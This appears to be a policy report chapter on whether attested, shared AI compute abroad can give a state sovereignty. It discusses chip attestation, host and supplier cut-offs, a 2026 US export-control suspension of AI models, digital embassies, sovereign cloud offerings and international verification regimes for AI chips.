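Petrie and Aarne resolve much of the dispute by asking what the parties want the chip to guarantee. Tamper evidence is enough for checking past use if the cheat fears being caught. A promise about future use needs a chip that disables itself before an attacker can remove the controls. To protect secret data, such as the medical records of A's citizens, the chip has to erase its keys and contents as soon as it detects an intrusion, because later proof that somebody had copied the data would not undo the leak.

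Self-disabling chips would create a new danger: anyone who could trigger the mechanism could destroy the data centre. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore proposes keeping the tamper detector separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. H could still trigger it by force, but that would leave H with 10,000 useless chips.

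## Does verifiable control amount to sovereignty?

Suppose the protections in H all work. The chips' keys are genuine, joint guards watch the building, and A can prove what its 5,000 accelerators are running. A's government might still wonder whether this is as good as owning a data centre at home. Its ministers would probably say they want sovereignty over their computing, but sovereignty can mean several things, and the tools in H provide some of them much better than others.

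### Four meanings of sovereignty

Sovereignty can mean secrecy, where no foreigner can read country A's data or models. It can also mean control over what runs, so that A alone chooses its programs and nobody can alter them. A third meaning is continuity of service, which requires that the machines keep working when A needs them. Finally, it can mean the rule of A's own law, under which its parliament and courts decide who may see the data, which uses are legal and who pays when something goes wrong.

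A state can have one of these without the others. An encrypted backup in a hostile country may be secret, but its owner can't count on getting it back. A data centre on A's soil is under A's law, but a foreign company that runs it may be able to read everything inside.

Writers use "sovereignty" to mean different things. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026) found that some use the term to mean self-sufficiency in AI, which the paper calls practically impossible, while others mean more say over parts of the supply chain and secure access to the rest. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) separates legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see what a system is doing, make decisions about it and carry them out.

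Secrecy and continuity of service protect against different threats. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that a state at the hub of a global network can watch the traffic that passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off (the chokepoint effect). Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, apply this to AI, where the hub is a handful of companies and their cloud services. Encryption and attestation protect A from being watched, but they cannot stop someone from switching off the machine A relies on.

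| Meaning | Attested shared compute in H | A data centre that A owns at home |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Strong against administrators, weaker against physical attack | A's own staff guard the machines, but flaws in foreign chips still matter |
| Control over what runs | A checks each program before releasing its data | A loads what it likes, but may still want attestation to catch dishonest staff |
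| Continuity | Depends on H, the operator and S | Depends on conditions at home and on S for new chips and updates |
| A's own law | Only as far as H and S agree | Applies fully, though S keeps its power over the suppliers |

### The argument for control without ownership

Supporters of shared compute could make the following argument:

1. Sovereignty over compute is control over how it is used, not ownership of the machines or their location.
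2. A state can express that control as a set of properties that somebody can check.
3. The proof of those properties does not depend on the party the state is guarding against.
4. The control survives a dispute.

If all four premises are true, attested shared compute can serve a state's sovereignty as well as compute it owns.

There is good evidence that ownership and location are not enough for control. Noetra, a Japanese AI project with 44 investors, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia GPUs, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the cluster will remain exposed to US jurisdiction. Keeping machines at home can even be a weakness. Ukraine's government data centres were targets at the start of Russia's invasion, and moving data and services elsewhere helped the state keep working, according to the Tony Blair Institute. *Sovereign 2.0* (Stark and Wilkie, 2026) therefore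 defines sovereignty by control, so other parties may own parts of the system as long as the state can govern, run and recover it, and no single provider or country can dictate what happens in a crisis.

But ownership also includes the power to decide matters that nobody anticipated, which economists call residual control. Suppose an epidemic breaks out and A wants to switch its machines from training to forecasting. At home, it can tell its staff to do so. In H, inspectors may have to approve the new program, and B may object that it breaks their agreement. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure (2026)* cites studies in which data location and policy made control look greater than it was, because autonomy depended on ownership, supply chains and where the machines were. So ownership still helps with control, though it is not sufficient.

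The claim that a state can express control as checkable properties holds up well in ordinary conditions. Stark and Wilkie ask who can change the rules, who can log in as an administrator, who holds the encryption keys, where the logs are and who takes charge in an emergency. An auditor can check the answers. The European Commission already uses a similar list when it buys cloud services. It scores bidders' sovereignty on eight objectives, ranging from legal jurisdiction to the supply chain, and sets minimum levels. One objective is environmental, so without the minimums a provider might offset foreign control of its software with an excellent environmental score.

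Control during a crisis is harder to verify. Stark and Wilkie find that most existing frameworks concentrate on normal operation, and that few define who may move a service or order its recovery when normal arrangements fail. An auditor can confirm today that A holds its own keys, but not that H will honour a treaty next year. No measurement of a machine can establish which country's courts have final authority. Verification therefore covers secrecy and control over workloads much better than it covers continuity of service or the authority of A's own law.

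Whether the proof is independent depends on whom A is guarding against. If A fears a dishonest administrator or B, the chip's signature is good evidence, because neither normally has the signing key. If A fears H, the proof is only as good as the locks and guards that keep H's experts away from the chips. If A fears S, the proof fails, because a company under S's law certifies the keys. Even in the simplest case, A may misjudge whom it has to trust. *SoK (2025)*, a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, found that customers often have to trust different parties for attestation than they would expect.

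In a dispute, A can withhold its decryption key at any time, which stops its work in H and leaves the stored data unreadable, but it cannot make the machines run. Three possible disputes show how much this matters.

### A US demand for A's data

Suppose an American company owns the operator in H. Chatham House explains that the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to provide access to data they store there or abroad. The government of Canada, a US ally, warned in a November 2025 paper that such foreign claims put the country's control over its data at risk.

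The company receives a demand for A's medical records. It has the encrypted files, but A's server at home holds the decryption key and releases it only to machines that pass attestation. The company can therefore hand over the files but cannot decrypt them. Adding a copying function to the training program would not help, because the altered program would fail attestation.

Holding the keys would not be enough without the protected machine. Many cloud products let customers manage their own keys, but if the provider's ordinary software then receives the key to do its work, this protects only stored data.

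The company could still hand over useful information, such as A's bills, job times and traffic volume. These could reveal that A had begun a large training run, though not what was in the data.

Copied files can also become readable later. Stark and Wilkie warn of adversaries who collect encrypted data now and wait for quantum computers to break the encryption. The weak point in A's protocol is the message that carries the decryption key to H. If A protects that message with RSA or elliptic curves, somebody who records it could later use a quantum computer to recover the key and open the files. Medical records stay sensitive for decades, so A should use a newer method designed to resist quantum computers.

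Attestation works well in this case, but it protects only A's secrets. A's privacy law may forbid anyone to disclose medical records without an order from A's courts, yet the company would have handed over the files, encrypted or not, on a foreign government's orders. A would have kept its secrets, but the company would have followed foreign law instead of A's.

### The host state cuts the power

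Suppose relations with H worsen halfway through A's training run, and H orders the operator to switch off A's servers. The machines stop answering requests for attestation, so A knows within minutes that something has happened. A's records remain encrypted on H's disks, and the processors lose their temporary keys when the power goes off.

A loses whatever work it has not saved, but it can limit this loss fairly easily by sending an encrypted copy of the run home every day. Training software usually keeps around 16 bytes of working data for each parameter, so a full copy of a run with 400 billion parameters would be 6.4 terabytes, which A could send in about 85 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

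Finding other machines is much harder. Cruzes rates training as the least portable kind of AI work, because thousands of chips have to constantly exchange results within strict time limits. If A had only 1,000 similar accelerators at home, the last 20 days of a run designed for 5,000 would take at least 100 days.

H also has less drastic options. The Tony Blair Institute warns that in a trade dispute a host could use tariffs, regulatory delays or compliance checks to make access slower or more expensive. It also notes that when a hosted system fails, it may be unclear whether the cause was a technical fault or a political act. Attestation cannot settle that question, because a chip without power sends nothing in either case.

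A well-meaning host may also fail to keep the machines running. In 2026, drone strikes damaged Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Stark and Wilkie report that two of Amazon's zones in the Emirates were significantly impaired and that services that depended on them were also affected. Those customers needed a working copy of their service elsewhere and the authority to switch to it, and a promise of non-interference would not have given them either.

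### The supplier state stops certifying chips

S has no switch in the building, but its company supplies certificates, lists of withdrawn keys, reference measurements and firmware updates. Suppose S orders the company to stop providing these to anyone in H.

At first, the chips would keep running and signing reports, because they already have their keys and certificates. A could check these reports against the reference values it had saved. The difficulties would start with the first serious security flaw. The company would not be allowed to send H a fix, so A would have to either stop work or run on chips it knew someone could break into.

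The data centre would also shrink as chips failed, because A could not verify new ones without certificates. With about five hardware failures a day, of which perhaps one ruined a chip, H would lose about 365 chips a year, or less than 4%. A could probably finish its current job, but it could not plan on using the data centre for many years.

S might go further and have the company revoke the certificates of every chip in H. A's own software does the checking, so A could ignore the revocation and rely on a saved list of the chips' public keys. But then A could no longer tell a political revocation from a real warning that somebody had stolen a key.

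Operating licences would make S's order much more powerful, because chips that needed S's signature every week would all stop within about a week. A should therefore insist on joint approval, or on fallback rules that keep its hospitals' models running.

Owning the machines would solve only part of this problem, because Noetra would also need spare parts and firmware from Nvidia. But a state with its own data centre can carry on without attestation because its own staff guard the machines, and A does not have that option in H. In this respect, attested shared compute depends on the supplier more than owned compute does.

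### The model suspension of June 2026

The United States has shown how quickly a supplier state can act, through an order that concerned AI models, not chips. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

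Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and because Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

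Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic and the platforms could not bypass it. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy.

A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) counters that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities.

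In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence immediately, without public consultation. Lawyers still disagree about whether the law allows this use of export controls. One question, raised in a Harvard Law Review essay, is whether a company has exported anything when a foreigner sends its model a prompt and receives a reply.

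On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, with a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases.

France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, replies that the order may have been a mistake but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Americans lost the models too, which supports Christakis's view of the motive. But a hospital in A that relied on Fable would have lost access that weekend whatever the motive.

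### Would a nationality check have narrowed the cut-off?

Anthropic shut out Americans only because it could not tell them from foreigners. A verifiable usage control might have let it distinguish the two. The US government could have issued digital credentials to citizens and permanent residents, and an attested program on Anthropic's servers could have refused every request without one. As with a proof of age, the program would not need to learn the user's name, and the Commerce Department could confirm from the servers' attestation reports that the rule was in force.

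Such a system would probably have spared many American users, but only if it had existed before that Friday. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, concludes that AI companies now have to evaluate whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality.

A nationality check would also have made mistakes. A program can check a credential, but an American can lend one to a foreign colleague or pass on the model's answers. Much of the traffic comes from companies' software, which has no nationality. The order allowed no errors, and Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. With 100 million users, a check that wrongly admitted one foreigner for every 10,000 users would let in 10,000 people the order excluded.

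The government could instead have required a stronger filter for all users, and attestation could then have shown that every server used the approved version. But the two sides disagreed about whether Anthropic's filter was good enough, not whether it was running, and attestation cannot show that a filter is good enough. Testing helped more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards before access returned. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States lacks both a standard process for such evaluations and proportionate remedies for the problems they reveal.

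None of this would have helped A much. A perfect nationality check would have excluded A's officials, hospitals and companies. It might even have prolonged their exclusion. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted to settle the dispute quickly because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. If Americans had kept their access, the ban would have harmed the United States less, and the government would have been under less pressure to lift it.

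A more useful control for A would be an exemption agreed in advance. S could promise that an attested hospital service with an approved filter would keep running during any general suspension, and A could let S verify the filter without showing S the patients' questions. The technology would make that promise safer for S to give, but it would not stop S from breaking it.

### What digital embassies add

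When one state has to rely on another's promises, the usual remedy is a treaty or a law. Two frameworks for digital embassies appeared in May 2026. The World Economic Forum describes five areas in which the host and guest states need to build trust: political commitment, the legal agreement, data management, technical safeguards and day-to-day operation. The Tony Blair Institute divides the arrangements into four tiers according to what the guest state wants, from a simple backup to large amounts of computing power for AI.

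The Forum and the Institute both recommend that the guest keep control of encryption. The Forum wants the agreement to permit end-to-end encryption, with no intermediaries holding keys. It also wants a log of every access request, whether from the host or anyone else, and an independent body, such as a joint commission, to review audits and data from the machines. The Institute lists functions that a state should never hand over, including cryptographic control, identity and access management, and the ability to audit.

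These safeguards mainly reduce the host's power to look inside. They also give A a legal right to have its own law apply in H, which no chip can provide. How secure that right is depends on its legal form. Estonia's arrangement rests on a treaty, which binds the host as a state. Bahrain's scheme rests on a domestic law. The Forum notes that such schemes are faster to set up, but a later parliament could presumably change the law without A's consent.

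The frameworks rely on preparation to protect continuity. The Forum recommends written plans for moving to another provider, regular drills, and a guarantee that a surge in the host's demand will not displace the guest. The Institute wants states to decide in advance who can order a move, and to rehearse for sanctions and armed conflict as well as equipment failure. It also suggests two-way arrangements. If A hosted some of H's critical systems in return, H would have a good reason to keep A's machines running.

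The Institute acknowledges that relying on a single host or provider can "shift rather than remove risk". In its highest tier, where a state goes abroad for AI computing, the host's guarantees may not cover embargoes, the provider's own access or how the provider allocates computing power. A treaty between A and H does not bind S or the company that makes the chips.

S should therefore be a party to any agreement about the data centre in H. For example, it could promise to give 12 months' notice before stopping firmware updates, and to leave A with everything it needs to keep checking the existing chips. The agreement would also have to reconcile A's privacy with the inspections that B and S want.

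### "Sovereign" products from the large technology companies

Companies sell a quicker solution. Meinhardt and colleagues reviewed the main sovereignty products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and found real benefits, including local storage of sensitive data and, for some developers, their first access to GPUs. But they also found that the products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" a country's dependence on the sellers.

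| Type of product | Example | Dependence it reduces | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own cloud with extra controls | Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud | The provider's ability to read data | The provider still runs the service and answers to US law |
| Cloud run by a local partner | S3NS and Bleu in France | US power to demand data from the operator | The technology comes from Google or Microsoft |
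| Disconnected cloud on the customer's premises | Google Distributed Cloud | The provider's day-to-day control | Foreign hardware and software |
| Locally run "AI factory" | Telconet in Ecuador | Foreign hosting and operation | Nvidia's chips, and the cost of rewriting software to leave them |
| Local access to a foreign model | OpenAI for Countries | The need to send data abroad | A model that the country cannot inspect or retrain |

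The first type comes closest to the protections in H. Microsoft's customers can keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and withdraw them at any time. That helps against demands for data, as in the CLOUD Act case, but Microsoft could still have to stop the service.

Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read this promise as an admission that the extra controls do not remove American jurisdiction. A court case would also have been slow to help in June 2026, when the order took effect immediately and Anthropic suspended its models within hours.

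Having a local partner run the cloud changes who receives the order. S3NS uses Google's technology, but the French company Thales owns most of it. Amazon uses a weaker version of this arrangement for its European Sovereign Cloud. The staff live in the European Union and the infrastructure is separate from Amazon's other data centres, but Amazon still owns the whole business through German subsidiaries. Meinhardt and colleagues consider its legal protection narrower for that reason.

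A disconnected cloud protects continuity best, because the customer can keep it running without a connection to the provider. A domestic data centre with a large stock of spare parts would give similar protection. Over several years, however, both would need new chips and software fixes. Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about whether some disconnected clouds are fully disconnected.

A provider may also withdraw for business reasons. OpenAI shelved its Stargate UK project, which was part of Britain's plans for domestic AI, though no government ordered it to. A contract that provides compensation is better for A than nothing, but it wouldn't let A finish a training run that the withdrawal interrupted.

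### Exit and redundancy

Nobody can force H, S or a company to keep serving A, so A needs alternatives to ensure continuity. Brookings recommends stocks of accelerators, software that can move between providers, investment in other chip makers, and models with published weights as a fallback. A state can run such a model on any suitable machine, and the model's developer cannot switch it off.

A second host protects A against being cut off by H, but not by S. Suppose H has a 5% chance of cutting A off in any year, and S has a 3% chance. With one host, A's total risk is about 7.9% a year. A second host with the same risk as H, but independent of it, reduces the total to about 3.2%. A third reduces it only to 3.0%, because S could still cut A off everywhere at once. At that point, A would do better to spend its money on chips from another country, or on a reserve at home, than on more hosts.

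Keeping a complete reserve would defeat the purpose of sharing. At $30,000 a chip, another 5,000 accelerators would cost A $150 million, not including a building or electricity. A reserve of 500 would cost $15 million. It would be far too small to continue the training run, but it would fill 62 eight-GPU servers, enough to run finished models for several essential services. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly think most states can control how they run and deploy models but cannot train new ones at the leaders' pace.

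A can therefore sort its work by how long it could manage without each task. Training a medical model in H makes sense, since attestation protects the records and a three-month delay would be expensive but tolerable. The system that hospitals use every night to assign ambulances should be able to run at home, even if A normally runs it more cheaply abroad. Attested shared compute may serve A about as well as its own machines for work that can wait, but for work that can't, A also needs to keep some machines of its own.

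Europe, Russia and China have together spent tens of billions of dollars on this kind of independence in satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its GPS satellites until 2000, and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis after that. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, while Russia revived its system and China built a new one.

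## Who would have to accept the controls, and why they may refuse

A control that reassures one party usually gives it some power over another. If one party can withhold licences from another's chips, it can stop a forbidden training run, but it can also use that power to win a trade dispute. A location check shows that the accelerators have stayed in the agreed place, but it also reveals where their user does its work. Whoever approves the software for the machines can block a weapons programme, but can also block a competitor's product.

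Ansari concludes that the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states would refuse to let a single government hold that power. Requiring joint approval by several states would divide the power without removing it. Controls that only produce evidence are easier to accept. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that chips that verify claims but enforce nothing would give states no coercive power they lack today. That argument slightly understates the risk, since a report that a state had broken a rule could justify sanctions against it, whether or not the rule was fair.

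### Buyer states that fear an off-switch

Countries that buy foreign chips and models seem to worry more about losing access than about dangerous AI. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, draws on research with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and on a workshop held on 17 June 2026, five days after the US order that suspended Claude Fable 5. According to the memo, people abroad reacted mainly to the idea that the United States could use a "kill switch", and rogue AI agents and biological threats seemed remote by comparison. The workshop participants were experts from universities, companies and civil society, so the memo is only indirect evidence of what governments would accept.

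Advocates of hardware controls mostly argue that the controls would protect against catastrophic AI. A minister in country A who thinks such a catastrophe is unlikely has little reason to give foreigners a new way to stop A's machines.

In return for accepting the controls, S could offer A something it wants more, such as guaranteed access to the best chips and models. The Stanford memo discusses this kind of bargain but finds that other countries often do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner. Without trust, A can rely on the guarantee only about as far as it can retaliate if S breaks it. India has valuable data and Brazil has energy, but many states have nothing comparable to bargain with. Even those that do may be able to use their leverage only once before the companies that depend on them find another source.

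A better reply is that S can already stop firmware updates and new sales without asking anyone. If A accepted licences that S could not withhold alone, and received a treaty promise of continued updates, it might be less exposed than now. But S would have to give up some of its power, and it has no obvious reason to do that for a small buyer.

### China and the H20

In mid-July 2025, the United States let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a chip designed to comply with export limits, to China. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip. Tang (2025) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* that the regulator cited unnamed American experts for the claim that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. The regulator also pointed to US lawmakers' demands for tracking. Nvidia replied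 that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* says that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. But within two weeks, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or national security work.

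The complaint may have been partly commercial. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Beijing has used US export controls to justify large investments in Chinese chip makers such as Biren and Moore Threads. But the suspicion is hard to dismiss on technical grounds, because outsiders cannot rule out a hidden function in a chip when its maker also certifies the chip's attestation key.

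A joint examination would best answer the charge that the chips contain backdoors. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that rivals would need multilateral audits of hardware and software to be confident that there were no secret backdoors. Examining the H20 this way would have required Chinese engineers to study designs that Nvidia regards as trade secrets and that the US government might not allow it to share.

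Chinese critics also object to inspections. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) examines a draft rule that the US government withdrew in March 2026. According to press leaks, anyone buying more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would probably have needed prior approval, and would have had to disclose the data centre's purpose, the customers renting it and the design of their models. For purchases above 200,000 chips, the host government would have had to give security guarantees and the buyer to invest in American AI. If the 10,000 accelerators in H were GB300s, they would have fallen in the middle tier.

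Under the draft, American officials might also have claimed the right to enter foreign data centres and read their logs. The Fudan authors argue that such a building would increasingly become an American "enclave" in another country, and complain that the transparency would be one-way. Reciprocal inspections would answer that complaint, but American officials have their own fears. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists concern about Chinese espionage among the reasons an international AI agency might have to begin without China.

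### Companies with sales and secrets to protect

Nvidia opposes built-in controls on both security and commercial grounds. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It argues mainly that a switch built into every chip creates a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. Its example is the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption chip backed by the US National Security Agency, which gave the government a way to obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and CSIS adds that European and Asian firms began selling alternatives on the promise of privacy.

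The security argument is strong against a secret backdoor or a switch with one master key. It is weaker against a licence scheme with a published design, in which chips contain only public keys and several states must sign each licence. A fault in such a scheme could still stop thousands of machines at once. Nvidia also distinguishes hardware controls from optional software that the customer controls, but that distinction is less clear now that it plans to make its location tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

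CSIS thinks buyers might turn to chip makers in countries such as France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel, whose products would seem politically neutral even if they were no better. It compares this to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because its software gives the US control over it. The threat to sales of the most advanced AI chips is still mostly hypothetical, because Nvidia's customers have few equivalent alternatives. A rule that applied to every chip maker would remove the neutral sellers' advantage, but every state that makes such chips would have to agree to it.

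Cloud and AI companies worry more about what inspectors might learn. Belfield recalls that the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared for its trade secrets. Under a rule like the withdrawn US draft, cloud companies might also have to disclose their customers' identities to get chips, and might lose customers by doing so. CSIS also points out that some data centres are kept offline for security, and that a chip that regularly reports to an outside server gives attackers another way in.

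Many of these concerns have good technical answers. Property attestation can prove a test result without revealing the model. Belfield suggests that inspectors check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment. For the most sensitive work, the UN board describes neutral data centres that rival states would build and guard together. But it warns that today's confidential computing would probably not withstand every attack a state could make. Companies can therefore be fairly confident of keeping secrets from a competitor, but less so from a foreign intelligence service.

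### Surveillance and unequal influence

Civil-liberties critics fear how governments would use the system once they had built it. Ansari cites warnings by Sastry, Heim and others that monitoring could expose private information and that an oppressive government could misuse a register of chips. Attestation can serve bad purposes as well as good ones, since the same report that proves every prompt goes through a weapons filter could prove that every prompt goes through one that blocks criticism of H's government.

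Supporters reply that the controls would cover few chips. Belfield cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up about one in 400,000 of all chips, so nobody would need to monitor laptops or phones. That narrow scope protects people who run small models at home, but millions of others use chatbots that run on those few chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concedes that a global regime would have significant potential for abuse, and recommends that several major states approve every rule. That would make it hard for one government to impose its political goals, but would protect less against a rule that suited all the governments involved, such as one letting each of them identify anonymous users.

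States with little computing power object instead that others would make the rules. Ansari cites work by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who distinguish a "Compute South", with limited influence over how AI develops, from a "Compute Desert", with almost none. Critics have long said that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) unfairly divides the world into states that may have a dangerous capability and states that may not, and a chip agreement could create the same division.

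To attract these states, the agreement would probably have to give them computing power or models. The IAEA both promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks for misuse, and Belfield wants an AI agency to have the same double role. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a leading developer could install a model on protected chips in another country. The recipient could use the model privately and nobody could withdraw it, but the recipient could not copy it or remove its safeguards. This would be a better offer for a small state than an inspection visit, because the state would get a service it couldn't build itself.

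### Who decides, and what happens after a breach

Even if every party accepted the controls in principle, someone would have to write the list of permitted software. A's engineers may change their program every week, and each change produces a new hash. If S had to approve every version, it could delay A's medical model for months without refusing it. If A approved its own programs, the list would not restrain A. A joint panel might work if a program counted as approved when no one raised a reasoned objection by a set deadline. The panel would need to read A's source code, so A would need a say in who sat on it.

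Control of the signing keys matters because whoever holds enough of them can stop the machines. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* leaves open who would have the power to set rules, which could be the chip's owner, a large group of states or anyone in between. An international agency could also hold a key, but its staff and offices would be exposed to pressure in whatever country hosted them.

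Suppose inspectors find a broken seal on one of B's servers, and B blames a careless technician. In the nuclear regime, inspectors report to the IAEA's 35-member board, which decides whether a state has broken its obligations and can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The board's members are states with their own interests, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a response. A licensing system could instead automatically withhold B's next licence until B explained the broken seal. That would avoid the veto, but a faulty sensor could then stop an honest tenant.

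If the judges decide that B cheated, the other states can publish the finding, refuse to sell B new chips or shut down the chips it already has. Slower penalties leave more time to correct a mistaken finding. Belfield argues that refusing new chips is a serious penalty because developers cannot stockpile them. Each generation is out of date within years or even months, so B would gradually fall behind. But refusing new chips would not prevent B from finishing a forbidden training run that needed only three more weeks. Shutting down its existing chips would, but that goes well beyond the nuclear precedent. The IAEA has no power to switch off a reactor remotely, which may be one reason that 178 states had joined it by 2024.

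### The main proposals, and how each would find hidden sites

Belfield proposes two institutions that would support each other. An International AI Agency would set standards for the most advanced AI, inspect data centres and help its members share the benefits. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. In the FlexHEG proposal, the chips would enforce rules that several states had agreed to. CSIS prefers a voluntary scheme, in which companies that let others verify how they use their chips would get easier access to American technology.

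| Proposal | Who runs it | Penalty for a breach | How it would look for undeclared sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency modelled on the IAEA | An international agency, eventually with inspectors | A finding of non-compliance | Company reports, remote monitoring and inspections, mainly at known sites |
| Chip agreement modelled on the NPT | The states that make and export advanced chips | No new chips | A register that follows each chip from the factory to its destruction, with random audits |
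| Joint FlexHEG licences | A group of states that sign the rules | The chips refuse to run | Monitoring of chip factories, a database of chips, rewards for whistleblowers, and espionage |
| Voluntary scheme among allies | Companies and allied governments | Loss of easier access, and punishment for persistent offenders | Customs data, investigations and intelligence shared among allies |

The agency would be the most familiar kind of institution, but slow to build. The IAEA began in 1957 with rules that covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s. Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed arms control for much of the Cold War. The arms control agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, aerial photographs, seismographs and spies, which needed no cooperation from the other side.

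An agency that inspects only declared data centres will miss any that a state keeps secret. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons partly addresses a similar problem with challenge inspections, which let one member demand a visit to a suspicious site in another, though these help only if the member suspects the right site.

Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. With cooling, 5,000 H100s would draw roughly 7 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial site could use without attracting attention. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, recommend that states use their own means to monitor one another's investments in chips and power supplies, but they expect this to reveal only the broad outline of a programme. They also assume, to be cautious, that developers will learn to train large models across many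 small data centres with little loss of efficiency. In that case, inspectors would have to find the small sites too.

A register of chips is the most promising way to detect hidden data centres, because only a few factories make advanced chips. Belfield estimates that reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start one. It would take years to become reliable, since it would not show where earlier chips, including smuggled ones, had gone. The voluntary scheme is the weakest way to find hidden sites. It would give allies more information about honest companies, but a state that wanted to hide a data centre would not join.

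The FlexHEG proposal is the only one that could stop a violation while it was happening, but states that make their own chips could leave it by producing chips without the controls. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* summarises a simple model of when a state would gain by leaving. In a rough version, the present balance of power is worth 1, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose a state that left would have a 75% chance of winning, and an uncontrolled race carried a 10% risk of catastrophe. Leaving would then be worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as staying. At a 20% risk, leaving would be worth only 0.9, but a government that valued winning at 2 would still leave, because it would expect 1.2. The agreement would therefore be most fragile when one government valued victory highly and thought the risk of catastrophe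 was small.

Membership is a problem for the other designs too. Belfield thinks an agency made up of US allies is more likely than one that includes China. An allied agency would be easier to found, but it could not tell its members much about China, the country that worries many of them most.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a common goal, because joint institutions normally give their members enough information to see how the resources are used. They think rules about what other data centres may compute cannot be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort. A, B and H could therefore set up a jointly run data centre now, with staff from all three, and add stricter technical controls as they become available.

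### Will the opportunity last?

Some researchers argue that governments must act soon, while only a few companies can make advanced chips. A handful of governments could therefore require controls in almost every new advanced chip. Belfield found that each type of sensitive nuclear equipment had between 6 and 59 manufacturers, but many steps in the AI chip supply chain had only one to three. If China or others learned to make equivalent chips, buyers could avoid the controls by switching suppliers.

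Ansari gives two scenarios for when this leverage could erode, one around 2032 and one around 2036. If work on guarantee processors began now, Petrie and Aarne's finishing dates of 2030 to 2034 would be in time for the later scenario but might be too late for the earlier one. Ansari's years are illustrative, not forecasts, so the comparison shows only that there is little time to spare.

Ansari cites one assessment that China is generations behind in key areas, such as the lithography machines that make the most advanced chips, and another that some Chinese chips are approaching recent Western designs. In 2024 Belfield wrote that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away, because the existing supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build. Export controls may shorten that time. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls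 lead the rival to innovate faster.

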